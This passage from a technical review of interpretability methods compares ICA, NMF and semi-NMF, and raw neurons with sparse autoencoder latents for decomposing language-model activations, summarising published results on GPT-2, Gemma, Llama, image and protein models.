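w ← mean[z tanh(wᵀz)] − mean[1 − tanh²(wᵀz)] w

and then adjusts all the rows together so that they stay at right angles and keep length 1. It repeats this until the rows stop turning. The rule has no learning rate to tune.

Multiplying a centred activation by the matrix R = WK gives its component scores. The pseudoinverse of R, whose columns are the atoms, maps the scores back to an activation. The rows of W are orthogonal, but the atoms need not be, because undoing the whitening stretches the space. ICA can therefore find non-orthogonal directions, which PCA cannot.

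Suppose only f₁ and f₂ from the running example exist, and each is active half the time, independently of the other. The data are then four points, 0, f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂, which form a rhombus. PCA returns its two diagonals, which both mix the features. Whitening stretches the rhombus into a square. The average of G is 0.434 along a side and 0.389 along a diagonal. ICA picks the sides, which each correspond to one feature, because their average is further from the Gaussian value.

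### Why selective directions look non-Gaussian

Liu and Han start from the idea that a meaningful direction is usually selective, in that it responds strongly to a few contexts and hardly at all to others. They measure the resulting shape by excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardized values minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. For a feature that has strength 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 elsewhere, it equals

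1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

The excess kurtosis is about 95 for a feature on 1% of tokens and nearly 10,000 for a feature on one token in 10,000. The term p(1 − p) is the feature's variance, which PCA uses to rank directions, so kurtosis favors rare features whereas PCA favors common ones. Excess kurtosis is zero at about p = 0.21, so it can't detect features that are active about that often.

A random direction, by contrast, mixes small contributions from many features, and a sum of many roughly independent terms tends towards a Gaussian distribution. In all three models that Liu and Han studied, random directions were close to Gaussian, the decoder directions of public SAEs had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. ICA's higher kurtosis is expected because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because an SAE's loss does not include kurtosis.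 It suggests that the two methods capture some of the same structure.

### What ICA can recover

Unlike PCA, ICA is guaranteed to recover the sources of a linear mixture under certain assumptions. Suppose that every activation is a mixture x = As, where A is invertible, the sources in s are statistically independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. With enough data, ICA then recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale. It can't determine these three because x stays the same if the sources and the columns of A are reordered together, or if a source is multiplied by a nonzero constant and its column of A is divided by the same constant. ICA can't separate multiple Gaussian sources because their distribution, once whitened, is the same after any rotation.

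Language models probably violate these conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that classical ICA assumes exactly as many sources as dimensions, and that the underlying features may not be independent. For instance, features for French text and French place names will often occur together.

ICA can find at most n components because the rows of W are at right angles in the whitened space. In the full running example with three features, whitening only enlarges the hexagon, so the features stay 120 degrees apart and two axes at right angles can match at most one of them. ICA doesn't favor even that match, because the excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction and G, added over the two axes, averages about 0.82 at any rotation.

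Overcomplete versions of ICA handle data with more sources than dimensions. No linear map can separate that many sources, so these versions need an extra step to work out the coefficients, much as sparse coding does.

### Getting FastICA to converge on language models

Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 768 dimensions), Gemma-2-2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They took one million residual-stream activations per layer from random positions in a sample of public documents. Ordinary FastICA succeeded on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers.

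One reason is the rule for stopping. After every iteration, FastICA measures how far each row of W has turned, and it declares success only when every row has nearly stopped. A few slow or oscillating rows can therefore fail a layer in which hundreds of others have settled. The huge activations that distort PCA also interfere, since whitening depends on squared values. Liu and Han made three changes:

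- They divide every activation by its own length before centring, so that a few very long vectors no longer dominate the fit.
- If the strict test fails within the iteration limit, they accept the layer when 95% of its components have settled, and mark the others as unstable.
- If this test fails too, they halve the number of components and fit again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table gives the number of GPT-2 layers accepted, before any refitting with fewer components.

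| Activations per layer | Ordinary FastICA | With length normalization | With normalization and the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

At one million activations, the number of accepted layers rose from 2 to 10, and the total number of iterations fell from 3,492 to 2,741. Normalization raised the count to 8 under the strict test, and relaxing the definition of success added the other 2. The method is more reliable than before, but the improvement depends heavily on the sample size, and the contrast was largest at one million. With 100,000 activations, ordinary FastICA already succeeded on 7 layers, and normalization alone added none.

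Refitting can leave a layer with far fewer components than dimensions. In a random sample of Gemma components, all 47 from the residual stream have index numbers of 890 or lower. Liu and Han therefore probably fitted most Gemma layers with 1,152 components or fewer, half of the full 2,304. Their later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, has all 2,304 components in each of the 26 layers. It lists 50 iterations for every layer, which looks like a preset limit, and gives no convergence figures.

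### What the components respond to

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) had already applied ICA to simpler language data, 300-dimensional word embeddings that assign each word one fixed vector. They found axes with recognizable themes, such as Italian things or cars, and could describe a word as a combination of a few axes. PCA gave less clear patterns. They attribute the difference to information in the third and higher moments of the data, which remains after whitening.

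Activations inside a language model are harder to interpret because they depend on context. To test whether people could understand the components, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each of their three models. Expert annotators looked at the strongest examples for each component, proposed a label and tested it on new sentences. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "After" had a score of −22.4 on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", the strongest of any component. When the annotator changed the word to "when", the score shrank to −1.0 and the component fell to 18th.

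The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident about 127. A second expert checked those 127 with fresh pairs of sentences and found 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. The check narrowed many labels, for example from "Scientific research, Citation" to the full stop after a title in a reference list.

These are good results, but they provide little evidence about how ICA compares with SAEs. The annotators did not label SAE latents, principal components or random directions using the same procedure, and the second expert knew the first label. The sample also excluded components that had not settled. The failures could also come from a fairly small share of each model's components, since the 150 components vary in how unusual their distributions are.

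Among the published labels, kurtosis separates the clear components from the unclear ones fairly well. Only one of the 127 high-confidence components has an excess kurtosis below 2.6, while six of the eight unclear ones are at 1.2 or lower. However, the labelling tool showed annotators each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced their judgments. High kurtosis also doesn't guarantee a confident label. A Qwen component with a kurtosis of 184 got only a low-confidence label, "Memorized string in code snippet".

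The link between kurtosis and clear labels seems to come partly from how much context a component depends on. Liu and Han measured how many tokens of text the model needed before a component responded as it did with the full context, testing lengths of up to 11 tokens including the target. Components with higher kurtosis generally needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component that responds to a single word is easy to label because its best examples all contain that word. Of the 150 sampled components, 54 were mainly tied to a word. Ranking components by kurtosis would therefore put many word detectors at the top and push down some broader patterns that researchers may find more interesting.

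ICA also finds broader patterns. One component in layer 6 of GPT-2 became active around "bank" in a sentence about a bank visit and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The strongest SAE latents on the same sentence mostly peaked at one token or a short span.

### Probing with a few components

Liu and Han compared ICA with other methods on sparse probing, the SAEBench test in which a probe predicts a concept from the k most relevant units. Because ICA scores can be positive or negative, they split each component into a positive and a negative side and had the probe select between them. They did the same for PCA.

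Liu and Han averaged the results over eight datasets and two layers per model. ICA came close to the public SAEs on all three models and consistently beat PCA and ITDA, which uses stored activations as its dictionary. They published the scores as curves without a table, so the gaps are hard to compare with the noise that Chanin measured. He estimates that a gap between two single runs must be about 0.012 to exceed the noise at k = 5, and about three times as large at k = 1.

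The comparison with PCA is the most informative because both methods apply a linear map to activations and return at most n components, so they differ mainly in how they choose the axes. ICA's higher scores are good evidence that non-Gaussian axes match human concepts better than high-variance axes do.

It is less clear why ICA performs about as well as much larger SAEs. A small k may favor methods with a few broad units. An SAE with 16,384 latents can spread a topic such as world news over many narrow ones, so a probe limited to a handful of latents captures only part of the topic. Liu and Han tested this explanation with Matryoshka SAEs, whose training makes the first part of the dictionary usable on its own. On layer 12 of Gemma, these smaller dictionaries still scored below ICA, so dictionary size is not the whole explanation, at least in that layer.

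SAEBench averages each unit's values over all the tokens of a passage before it trains the probe, which may also help ICA. ICA scores are non-zero on nearly every token, so the average can combine many weak signs of a topic, while most SAE latents are zero on most tokens. This explanation is untested, but comparing the methods on single-token labels would show how much the averaging matters.

### Removing components

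Liu and Han also ran targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which sets the N units most relevant to each class to zero. In this test, they compared ICA only with public SAEs. ICA scored higher on all three models when N was small or medium. When N was large, the SAEs scored as well as ICA and sometimes better.

Removing the same number of features, N, takes away a much larger share of the ICA dictionary than of the SAE dictionary. GPT-2's ICA has at most 1,536 positive and negative component sides, so removing 500 takes away at least 32% of them, compared with 3% of an SAE with 16,384 latents. The project's website, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, gives this as the reason damage to the other classes rises at N = 500.

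At small N, the imbalance probably favors ICA. One side of an ICA component is non-zero on a large share of tokens, so setting it to zero changes the activations on all of them, while zeroing an SAE latent changes them only where it fires. TPP subtracts the damage to other classes but does not equalize the total change to the activations, which a fairer test would do.

TPP is also noisy, which is another reason for caution. Chanin trained four variants of an SAE from three random seeds each, and when 10, 20 or 100 latents were removed, a different variant scored best for each seed. Liu and Han cite this audit and advise against relying on TPP alone. The case for ICA therefore rests mostly on sparse probing, which involves no intervention.

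### Overlap with SAE directions

If ICA and SAEs found the same directions, ICA would simply be a way to get part of an SAE with less computation. Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to each ICA component (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). For each model, they reported the lowest, median and highest of these similarities among the audited components.

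| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the closest of 16,384 other random directions. The median ICA component is therefore much closer to its nearest SAE direction than chance would explain, though the two still differ noticeably. The weakest matches are no better than chance, and in those cases the nearest SAE latent was inactive on the example where the ICA component was strongest. In all six other cases, the nearest latent was active on that example.

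An SAE may still represent a weakly matched ICA component, because several latents together could capture it and this test checks only one latent at a time. For example, one poorly matched GPT-2 component, labelled "Water, Removed", responds to the word "water", which a large SAE would probably represent in some form.

The overlap can help check labels. A Gemma latent had the public label "positive affirmations and encouragement", but its nearest ICA component responded to stories about women. Liu and Han tested the latent on a sentence about a woman's hobbies and got an activation of 99.5. Changing the woman to a man reduced it to 77.0, and a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games gave 40.75. The public label was at best incomplete, but gender doesn't fully explain the latent either, since it still responded strongly when only the gender changed.

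### Why ICA is a complement to SAEs

*ICA Lens* doesn't report how well ICA rebuilds activations from a few active components, which is what SAEs are trained to do. A full set of n components rebuilds the activation exactly, but nearly all of them are active on every token. Fitting only k components does not necessarily improve on PCA. When Benson and colleagues fitted FastICA with k components to satellite embeddings, its explained variance matched that of PCA's first k components to within 0.001, because FastICA first whitens with PCA and then only rotates the axes within the same subspace. Choosing a different set of ICA components for each token might do better, as it did for PCA, but Liu and Han did not test this.

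ICA may also miss rare features. In a sample of a million tokens, a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 appears about 100 times, and one that occurs on one in a million appears about once. Kurtosis favors rare features, but ICA has at most 768 components for GPT-2 and 2,304 for Gemma, so it must leave most of them out if the model stores many more features than dimensions. Sparse probing would hardly detect this, because its labels are common categories.

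Liu and Han accept these limits. They recommend ICA as a first look at a model's activations, not a replacement for SAEs, to help researchers decide where training an SAE is worthwhile. Their evidence supports using ICA to find broad directions quickly in a model that has no public SAEs, but it doesn't show that ICA could supply the long list of specific features that people usually want from an SAE.

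There is little independent evidence so far. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the result leaves open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method with much room to improve. In *Future projects*, a list of open problems on the project's website, Liu and Han suggest fitting ICA to several kinds of text and combining the results, which could yield more than n directions. They also propose hybrids of ICA and SAEs. Memory is one obstacle because their software loads all of a layer's activations at once. This takes about 9 gigabytes for Gemma at standard precision, and they say it becomes a limitation for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

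## Non-negative and semi-non-negative matrix factorization

PCA and ICA reconstruct an activation by adding some components and subtracting others. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) only adds components, which tends to make them easier to interpret but rules out data with negative entries. A variant called semi-NMF also handles data with negative entries. It has matched or beaten SAEs in small tests on language models, but in a larger test on an image model it reconstructed activations much less accurately.

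### Why a ban on subtraction gives parts

Put N activations side by side as the columns of a matrix X with n rows. NMF looks for two smaller matrices with

X ≈ DZ, D ≥ 0, Z ≥ 0

that make the squared error as small as possible. D has k columns, the components, and each column of Z holds the k coefficients for one activation. The researcher chooses k in advance.

Suppose a layer with three neurons has two features, p = (1, 1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 1), each active half the time, independently of the other. PCA's components point along p + q = (1, 2, 1) and p − q = (1, 0, −1). To rebuild p, PCA starts from the mean, (½, 1, ½), and adds half of (1, 0, −1), which cancels the third neuron's activity. The second component therefore represents "p rather than q", which is not one of the layer's two features.

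NMF components can only add, so one can't cancel another. The third neuron is zero in p, so every component used to rebuild p must also be zero there. If two components rebuild all the data exactly, both must be combinations of p and q, and the only such combinations with a zero at the third neuron are multiples of p. The same argument with the first neuron gives q. NMF must therefore return the two features, up to scale.

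The argument works only if each feature is zero on some neuron that the other feature uses. With two neurons and the features (2, 1) and (1, 2), the single-neuron features (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the data just as well. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) accordingly warn in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* that NMF does not always recover parts and that its factors are not necessarily sparse.

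### From ReLU layers to residual streams

NMF suits activations that have just passed through a ReLU, since these are never negative. Many image classifiers have ReLU layers, and *CRAFT* (2022) applies NMF to their activations to find visual concepts. For a new image, *CRAFT* keeps D fixed and solves a small least-squares problem for the non-negative coefficients.

A residual stream has both positive and negative entries, which a product of non-negative matrices cannot reproduce. The feed-forward neurons of many current language models also take negative values, because their nonlinear functions are smoother than ReLU. Adding a constant can make every entry non-negative, but when Ding and colleagues tried this on a dataset of waveforms in two classes, semi-NMF's accuracy in sorting them fell from 0.590 to 0.503, where 0.5 was the lowest possible score. After such a shift, zero no longer means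 that a neuron is inactive, so the argument about parts no longer applies. Zero never had that meaning in a residual stream, which has no special axes.

Semi-NMF keeps Z ≥ 0 and lets D have entries of either sign. Rotating the activations rotates the components and leaves the coefficients unchanged, so the method does not depend on the choice of axes. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-NMF because the representations it decomposes have negative entries, and adds an L1 penalty on the coefficients on the assumption that each input contains few concepts.

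The sparsity penalty matters because non-negative coefficients alone no longer determine the components. In the hexagon from the first section, semi-NMF with three components can rebuild all six points exactly from f₁, f₂ and f₃, but also from −f₁, −f₂ and −f₃, or from any three vectors that surround the origin. The penalty rules out most of these alternatives, but −f₁, −f₂ and −f₃ remain as good as the true features unless single features are more common than pairs. Without a penalty, the codes are usually dense. In Ding and colleagues' tests on seven datasets, between 82% and 99.9% of semi-NMF's coefficients were non-zero.

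### The alternating updates

Finding D and Z together is hard, but each is manageable when the other is fixed. Ding and colleagues alternate between two steps:

1. Fix Z and solve for D by ordinary least squares, D ← XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹.
2. Fix D and multiply each entry of Z by the matching entry of √( ([DᵀX]⁺ + [DᵀD]⁻Z) / ([DᵀX]⁻ + [DᵀD]⁺Z) ).

Here [A]⁺ keeps the positive entries of A and sets the rest to zero, while [A]⁻ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. The numerator minus the denominator equals Dᵀ(X − DZ), which measures how well each component matches the remaining error. A coefficient therefore grows if increasing it would reduce the error, and shrinks if decreasing it would. Coefficients never become negative because each update multiplies them by a non-negative number. A coefficient that starts at exactly zero stays there, so Ding and colleagues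 start from k-means clusters and add 0.2 to every entry of Z.

Neither step can increase the error, but the procedure may stop at a local minimum with a higher error than a different starting point would have given.

Once D is fixed, semi-NMF finds the code for a new activation by solving an optimization problem, as sparse coding does. This takes more computation per activation than running an SAE's encoder, but it avoids the amortisation gap. In the hexagon example, with the true features as components and a small L1 penalty, the solver finds the correct active features at all six points. No one-layer encoder can do this while also reconstructing the points.

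### Components as groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply semi-NMF to the feed-forward neurons of language models. Each component is a list of weights over neurons that tend to fire together. After every update they keep only the largest 1% of the weights in each component (5% in GPT-2), so a component in Llama-3.1-8B involves about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons. This makes the components sparse, rather than the coefficients as in an SAE.

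Multiplying a component by the layer's output weights gives the direction that this group of neurons writes into the residual stream. The matching row of Z shows which tokens' activations the component helped reconstruct, and a researcher can use those tokens to label the component.

In one example, they factorized activations from 200 sentences about units of time and found that the components for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and that each day also has neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. This is good evidence that the model uses these groups of neurons, at least for one neat and very common set of concepts.

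Shafran and colleagues also apply semi-NMF repeatedly to the components it produces, with a smaller k each time, which merges narrow components into broader ones. In Llama, the broader component promoted 46% of the tokens that its narrower ones promoted, compared with 5% for unrelated pairs. They conclude that the hierarchy reflects the model's structure rather than an artifact of the method. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second factorization reconstructs each narrow component as a sum of broad ones, which would itself produce some overlap in their effects.

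### Detection and steering compared with SAEs

For the main comparison, Shafran and colleagues picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE latents with descriptions, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They fitted between 100 and 400 components to the resulting 200 sentences, in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They used two sets of SAEs:

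- Public SAEs, from which they drew 100 latents per layer at random. Other researchers had trained these on far more text, and on the output of the feed-forward layer instead of its neurons.
- Their own SAEs with 100 latents, trained on the same 200 sentences and the same neurons as semi-NMF.

The detection test measures whether a component matches its description. GPT-4o-mini writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers take the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the neutral sentences' average, so zero means the two averages are equal.

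More than 75% of the semi-NMF components scored above zero. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.81 means the similarity was about 2.2 times as high on fitting sentences as on others. Semi-NMF did about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it beat the small SAEs. But cosine similarity tests only the directions and ignores the SAE's encoder, including the learned thresholds that keep a latent off on unrelated text.

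In the steering test, the researchers amplified a component while the model continued the prompt "I think that". GPT-4o-mini graded the continuations from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two grades. Semi-NMF beat both sets of SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. Difference-in-means used 72 sentences of each kind per concept.

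However, the absolute scores were low. Semi-NMF averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2 in the five Llama layers, even though each component was scored on its best result over seven strengths and both signs. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA because earlier work found them weaker than SAEs at steering, so the test doesn't show what the non-negative coefficients add over those methods.

Neither set of SAEs allows an even comparison with semi-NMF. The public SAEs differ in training data, size, where in the network they read activations, and the source of their descriptions. The small SAEs use the same data and location as semi-NMF, but their 200 training sentences are probably only a few thousand tokens, while SAEs commonly train on hundreds of millions. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of these small SAEs and checked 2,520 saved versions, but they still report that training was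 unstable with so little data and that many latents fired too often or never fired. The result supports semi-NMF as the better choice for a small, focused set of texts, but it is weak evidence about which method would do better if both used the same large dataset.

### Accuracy and stability in image models

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) compared these methods on more data in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They wrote PCA, k-means, NMF and SAEs in a common form, much like the equation in the first section, and tested the first three on the last layer of image classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. In ResNet50, the relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. To test stability, they refitted each method on different subsets of the images and measured how much the concepts changed,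 which was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. NMF was thus slightly less accurate than PCA but much more stable.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) added SAEs to the comparison in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, with 90% of the coefficients at zero. They ran each method four times on the same data with different random seeds. To measure stability, they paired the atoms of two runs as closely as possible and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities, so a score of 1 means identical dictionaries.

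| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Semi-NMF left about a third of the variance unexplained, roughly three times as much as the TopK SAE, but its dictionaries were far more repeatable. Some of this repeatability may come from redundancy. The semi-NMF dictionary contained atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to each other, and atoms that are close together are easier to match across runs.

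The relaxed archetypal SAE, in the last row, is as stable as the factorizations and almost as accurate as the best SAE, which suggests that a method need not trade accuracy for stability. Its atoms are weighted averages of 32,000 cluster centres from the data, plus a small learned correction. Fel, Lubana and their co-authors took this constraint from an older method called archetypal analysis. It is similar to the constraint in convex-NMF, another method from Ding and colleagues, which requires every component to be a weighted average of data points. Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to be unstable because their atoms can point in any direction, and constraining the dictionary can largely remove this instability.

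Standard SAEs also had no advantage when the true concepts were few and known. Fel, Lubana and their co-authors made collages of four objects from sets of 9 to 20, and gave every method exactly as many atoms as there were objects. They scored each method by how accurately its best single atom detected each object. Semi-NMF beat the best standard SAE on all four image models, by 0.007 to 0.016, with scores of about 0.83 to 0.84. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because an atom that never fired would already be right 56% to 80% of the time if all objects were equally common. Archetypal SAEs reached about 0.95.

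### Choosing k, local optima and rare features

Neither NMF nor semi-NMF has a built-in way to choose the number of components, k, and changing k can change every component. In PCA, by contrast, the first 50 components stay the same however many more a researcher keeps. Shafran and colleagues found that larger values of k generally improved detection but worsened it in layer 12 of Gemma, possibly because k exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in the data.

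Local optima seem to be a smaller problem in practice. Shafran and colleagues got similar average scores whether they started from random numbers, k-means or a PCA-like factorization, although the random start needed more than twice as many iterations as k-means (3,325 against 1,484). Similar averages don't prove that the components were the same, but the high stability in DINOv2 suggests that they were.

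The most serious limit is poor coverage of rare features. A few thousand tokens will probably not contain a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens. Even in a larger sample, a component for that feature would reduce the total error very little, so a factorization with a few hundred components will usually represent more common features instead. Shafran and colleagues tested no more than 500 components and leave thousands to future work.

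The standard updates also need much more memory as the data grows, because they keep a coefficient for every component and every activation. With 400 components and 200 million activations, Z would have 80 billion entries. An SAE computes its codes batch by batch and can discard them. Fel, Lubana and their co-authors avoided the problem by fitting semi-NMF with gradient descent, as one would train an SAE, but this loses much of the method's simplicity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic large-scale comparisons on language models are still limited.

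## Raw neurons as the basis

Semi-NMF combines neurons into groups, but a researcher can also study each neuron on its own, which requires no fitting. Early papers on SAEs presented neurons as the baseline to improve on, and many researchers came to believe that each neuron responds to too many unrelated things to be useful. But a January 2026 paper found that neurons form circuits about as small as those made of SAE latents when they are read at a different point in the layer from the one used in an influential earlier comparison.

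### Where the coordinates are special

A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), first multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, which gives the MLP activations, h. Finally, it multiplies h by another matrix, W_down, to get the MLP output, m = W_down h, and adds m to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 14,336 entries and m has 4,096.

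The nonlinear function makes the axes of h special, because rotating them changes what the layer computes. Suppose two neurons with a ReLU receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU returns (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same input becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Researchers call such axes a privileged basis, though features need not line up with them.

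The entries of m have no such status, because they are simply coordinates of the residual stream.

Papers use the word "neuron" for both MLP activations and coordinates of the residual stream. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) and *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), apply it to any coordinate of a model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The meaning of "SAEs beat neurons" therefore depends on which kind was tested. If SAE latents beat MLP activations, training has improved on units that the model itself uses. Beating residual stream coordinates is a weaker result, because those axes are arbitrary and scored no better than random directions in the 2023 comparison.

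### What polysemantic neurons look like

Some neurons have a clear meaning. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists neurons for sentiment, French and base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters), among others. Many other neurons are polysemantic. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher who knows only that it is active can infer very little about the input.

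Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, the usual explanation for polysemanticity. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still mixed features. To see why, suppose a model has one on-off neuron and there are four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each determine the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron, so a network can be very sparse and still have neurons that are hard to describe.

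### Ratings of neurons and latents

Bricken and colleagues compared SAE latents with neurons on MLP activations, where neurons are most likely to do well. Their model had a single layer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

One member of the team, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He rated how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the unit's activations and the tokens the unit made more likely. Many polysemantic neurons look interpretable in their strongest examples, so the team sampled from evenly spaced intervals across each unit's whole activation range. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and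 the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Automated scoring gave the same ranking. Claude wrote an explanation for each unit and then used it to judge which tokens the unit would promote. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study used a single rater from the team and excluded 460 latents that never or almost never fired, but neither weakness seems likely to account for a gap between 0 and 12. The model's small size is a bigger concern, since a layer with 512 neurons may have to share them among features far more than a layer in a large model does.

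One of the latents that a search through neurons would miss responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron that correlates most strongly with this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part.

The ranking also held in a much larger model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a test on Claude 3 Sonnet in which Claude 3 Opus explained and scored 100 random latents and 100 random MLP neurons. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average, and also more specific. The latents came from the residual stream and the neurons from the MLP layer before it, so the two sets do not describe the same vector. The test is still better evidence than a comparison with residual-stream coordinates, because it used actual neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope*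 (2025) also argues for latents over neurons, for studying how models recall facts. On Gemma-2-9B, its latents scored about 0.64 for interpretability, roughly twice as high as ICA, the best of the other decompositions tested.

### Smaller circuits from SAE latents

Each of these ratings covers a single unit. Marks and colleagues asked how many units it takes to explain a behavior. A circuit is a set of units that accounts for what the model does on one task, and a smaller circuit is easier to study. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

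They used gradients to estimate how much each unit affects this preference, kept the units with the largest effects, and set all the others to their average values. Write s(C) for the model's preference for the correct verb with only circuit C intact, s(M) for the preference of the whole model, and s(∅) for the preference with every unit at its average. Then

faithfulness = (s(C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

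A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Completeness is the same ratio for everything outside the circuit. It should be close to 0, because the model should fail without the circuit.

Fewer than 100 SAE nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing a few SAE nodes also destroyed the behavior, while doing so with neurons required removing hundreds. Crowdworkers rated the SAE latents as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

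The method of counting units favored the SAEs. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so Marks and colleagues added the reconstruction error to the circuit as a separate node. Each error node has as many dimensions as the whole activation but counts as a single unit. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, and they also report circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

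Marks and colleagues also used the latents to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then reviewed the 67 latents in its circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The team gave up on the same procedure with neurons because essentially none were interpretable. Even when the team used labelled data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for gender, removing them only brought accuracy to 75.5% for profession and 73.2% for gender.

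This is one of the better demonstrations that SAE latents are useful. However, the neurons in all these tests were coordinates of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, none of which is a privileged basis.

### Neurons and latents in a protein model

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared neurons with latents in ESM-2-8M, a small language model whose tokens are amino acids. Biologists have already labelled many parts of proteins, so no language model has to describe what each neuron or latent represents. Simon and Zou tested 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites and structural motifs, and counted a neuron or latent as matching a concept if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.5.

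| | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,420 |
| Units that match a concept, at most per layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Distinct concepts matched, at most | 15 | 143 |

Much of the difference in the second row comes from dictionary size. The share that matches a concept is 14% for neurons and 24% for latents. The third row is more informative because many latents can match the same concept. A larger dictionary has more chances to match here too, but size alone does not produce matches, since an SAE trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched none of the biological concepts.

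The scoring rule probably helps latents more than neurons. Precision counts single amino acids, while recall counts whole regions, so a unit gets full recall if it fires at least once in every region of the right kind. For example, one latent fires at two positions in a type of region hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 1 under this rule but would be 0.011 under the usual definition. The rule is sensible for narrow units, which SAEs are more likely to produce. The neurons here are entries of each layer's embedding vector, so they belong to the residual stream.

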